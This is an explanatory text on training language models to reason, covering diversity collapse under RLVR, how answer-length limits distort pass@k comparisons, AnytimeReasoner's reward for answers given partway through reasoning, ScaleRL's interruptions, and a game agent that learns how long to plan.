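*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks how success rates change over a training run. On problems of medium difficulty, later passes through the training data maintained or improved the model's success rate when it had a few attempts at each problem, but lowered it when it had many. Some problems that the model had learned to solve became unsolvable again, even with 256 attempts. Stopping early could therefore help someone who plans to generate hundreds of answers to each problem.

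A limit on answer length can distort comparisons between trained and untrained models. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), untrained models tend to write longer and less disciplined chains of reasoning, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. This can create a crossing between the two models' pass@k curves or hide a real one.

### Training a model to be interrupted

Training usually rewards a model only for its final answer, and an attempt counts as a failure if the model runs out of tokens before giving one. The model therefore isn't rewarded for having an answer ready before it finishes reasoning. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* presents AnytimeReasoner, a method that rewards the model for the answers it could have given partway through its reasoning.

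For each training problem, the model writes a chain of reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. The program then does the following:

1. It cuts the chain after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, or uses the whole chain if it ended sooner.
2. After each cut, it adds a marker that ends the thinking and has the model write a final answer of at most 128 tokens. It does this four times per cut.
3. It checks the answers, which gives an average score for each cut.
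4. It weights the four scores by the probability of each budget and adds them up. Training maximises this expected score.

If the average scores at the four cuts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and all budgets are equally likely, the expected score is 0.425, the average height of the curve at those points. With a cut after every token, the expected score would be the area under the whole curve divided by the number of tokens, which evaluators also use to summarize learning curves. If longer budgets are more likely, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected score rises to 0.49.

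The intermediate scores also show which part of the reasoning was useful. Suppose the model would answer wrongly after 2,000 and 4,000 tokens but correctly after 6,000 and 8,000. With equal weights of 1/4, the reward still to come is 1/2 for tokens before the 6,000-token cut and 1/4 for tokens after it. The method then subtracts an estimate based partly on the scores at earlier cuts. Those scores are zero until the model finds the answer, so the passage where it finds the answer gets most of the credit. The usual method would give all 8,000 tokens the same credit.

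### What the lower bound guarantees

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* argues that training for interruptions doesn't have to sacrifice the quality of the full-length answer. To support this, it proves that the expected score is a lower bound on the full-length score. A model that is as good as possible at turning its notes into an answer does at least as well, on average, with the complete notes as with only the first part, because it could always ignore the rest. Each score in the weighted average is therefore at most the full-length score, and so is the average. In the example, the expected score is 0.425 and the full-length score is 0.6.

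The bound alone doesn't support the paper's inference that improving the expected score should also improve full-length answers. If training changed the four scores from 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.5 at every cut, the expected score would rise from 0.425 to 0.5 while the full-length score fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The proof also gives an upper bound on the full-length score, which is the expected score divided by the probability of the full budget. With equal weights and the original scores, this is 0.425 / 0.25 = 1.7, which doesn't restrict a score that can't exceed 1.

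Experiments are therefore needed to show whether full-length answers improve. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40,315 maths problems, and each training run took about 30 hours on eight processors. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five maths benchmarks. The middle column averages over 32 token budgets, from very short to 8,000.

| Training | Average over budgets | Full budget |
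|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| GRPO, the standard method | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 44.9 | 52.7 |
| AnytimeReasoner, longer budgets more likely | 45.6 | 52.6 |
| AnytimeReasoner, all budgets equally likely | 46.0 | 52.5 |

When all budgets were equally likely, AnytimeReasoner beat the standard method by an average of 3.0 points across budgets and by 1.8 points at the full budget. This version's advantage over the others was greatest at short budgets.

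Most of the improvement over the standard method came without rewarding early answers. The version in the third row, which rewards the reasoning only for the answer at 8,000 tokens, accounts for 1.9 of the 3.0 points. It still practises writing answers after all four cuts, and it uses the earlier scores to reduce noise in training. Drawing the budget at random added the other 1.1 points and lowered the score at the full budget by 0.2, a difference too small to mean much. A model can become considerably better at handling interruptions with almost no loss when it isn't interrupted.

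The benefit persisted in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the average over budgets improved by up to about 5 points during training. Full-length accuracy was also usually higher than with the standard method, but it varied a lot. In a separate test, the smaller model also did better with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens.

ScaleRL includes a milder form of the same idea. Khatri and colleagues interrupt overlong reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence that tells the model its time is up, after which it has to answer. They did this to keep responses from growing out of control, and the random cutoff helps the model cope with different lengths. Replacing the interruptions with a penalty for long responses gave no improvement. But because no cut comes before 10,000 tokens, the model gets no practice at answering after 2,000.

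### Choosing how long to think while the world moves

In the experiments described so far, the question stays the same while the model thinks. For a robot or a player in a fast game, the situation changes during that time, so a good decision can come too late. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) train an agent to decide how long to think about each decision.

The agent has a planner that simulates possible continuations of the game, and more simulations lead to better moves. It also has a fast reflex policy, which picks a move in about two milliseconds without simulation. At each decision, a small neural network called the gate chooses a planning time of one to four frames, and the planner runs 32 simulations per frame. If the gate chooses four frames, the reflex policy makes the first three moves while the planner works, and the planner makes the fourth.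 The planner accounts for the three reflex moves, so it plans for the situation in which its own move will arrive.

Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner first, then kept it fixed while the gate learned from the game's rewards. The gate is so much faster than the planner that deciding how long to think adds almost no time. They tested it on Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and on two board games in which the position stays the same while the player thinks but the player's clock runs down. They scored the board games by the expected result against other strategies.

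| Game | Best fixed planning time | Learned planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every strategy runs the same number of simulations per frame, so the gains must come from using them at better moments. Choosing the planning time at random did worse than any fixed time.

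The gate learned different behavior in each game. In Tetris, it reacts at once when the board is nearly empty and plans for longer when the board is full and a misplaced piece would do more harm. In Pac-Man, it plans for longest when the ghosts are far away and reacts immediately when one is close. A full board and a nearby ghost are both dangerous, but a Pac-Man player with a ghost next to it has no time to wait for a better plan.

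In the board games, the gate has access to the time left. With a short clock it nearly always chose the fewest simulations, and with a long one it used deeper searches much more often. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the remaining moves. A known deadline is a less severe problem than an unannounced stop, because the agent can spread its computation over the game.

Without retraining, the agents also worked when the game and the planner ran on separate processors in real time. At nine frames per second, their scores were close to those in simulation, though the slowest of three processor types missed deadlines at the highest frame rates.

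Muppidi and colleagues say that the approach should extend to any method that improves its decisions with more time, if the time needed for each budget is known. They tested it only with game planners that had a perfect simulator. A language model in a changing environment would usually have to predict what happens while it reasons, and a wrong prediction could result in a carefully reasoned answer to a situation that no longer exists.
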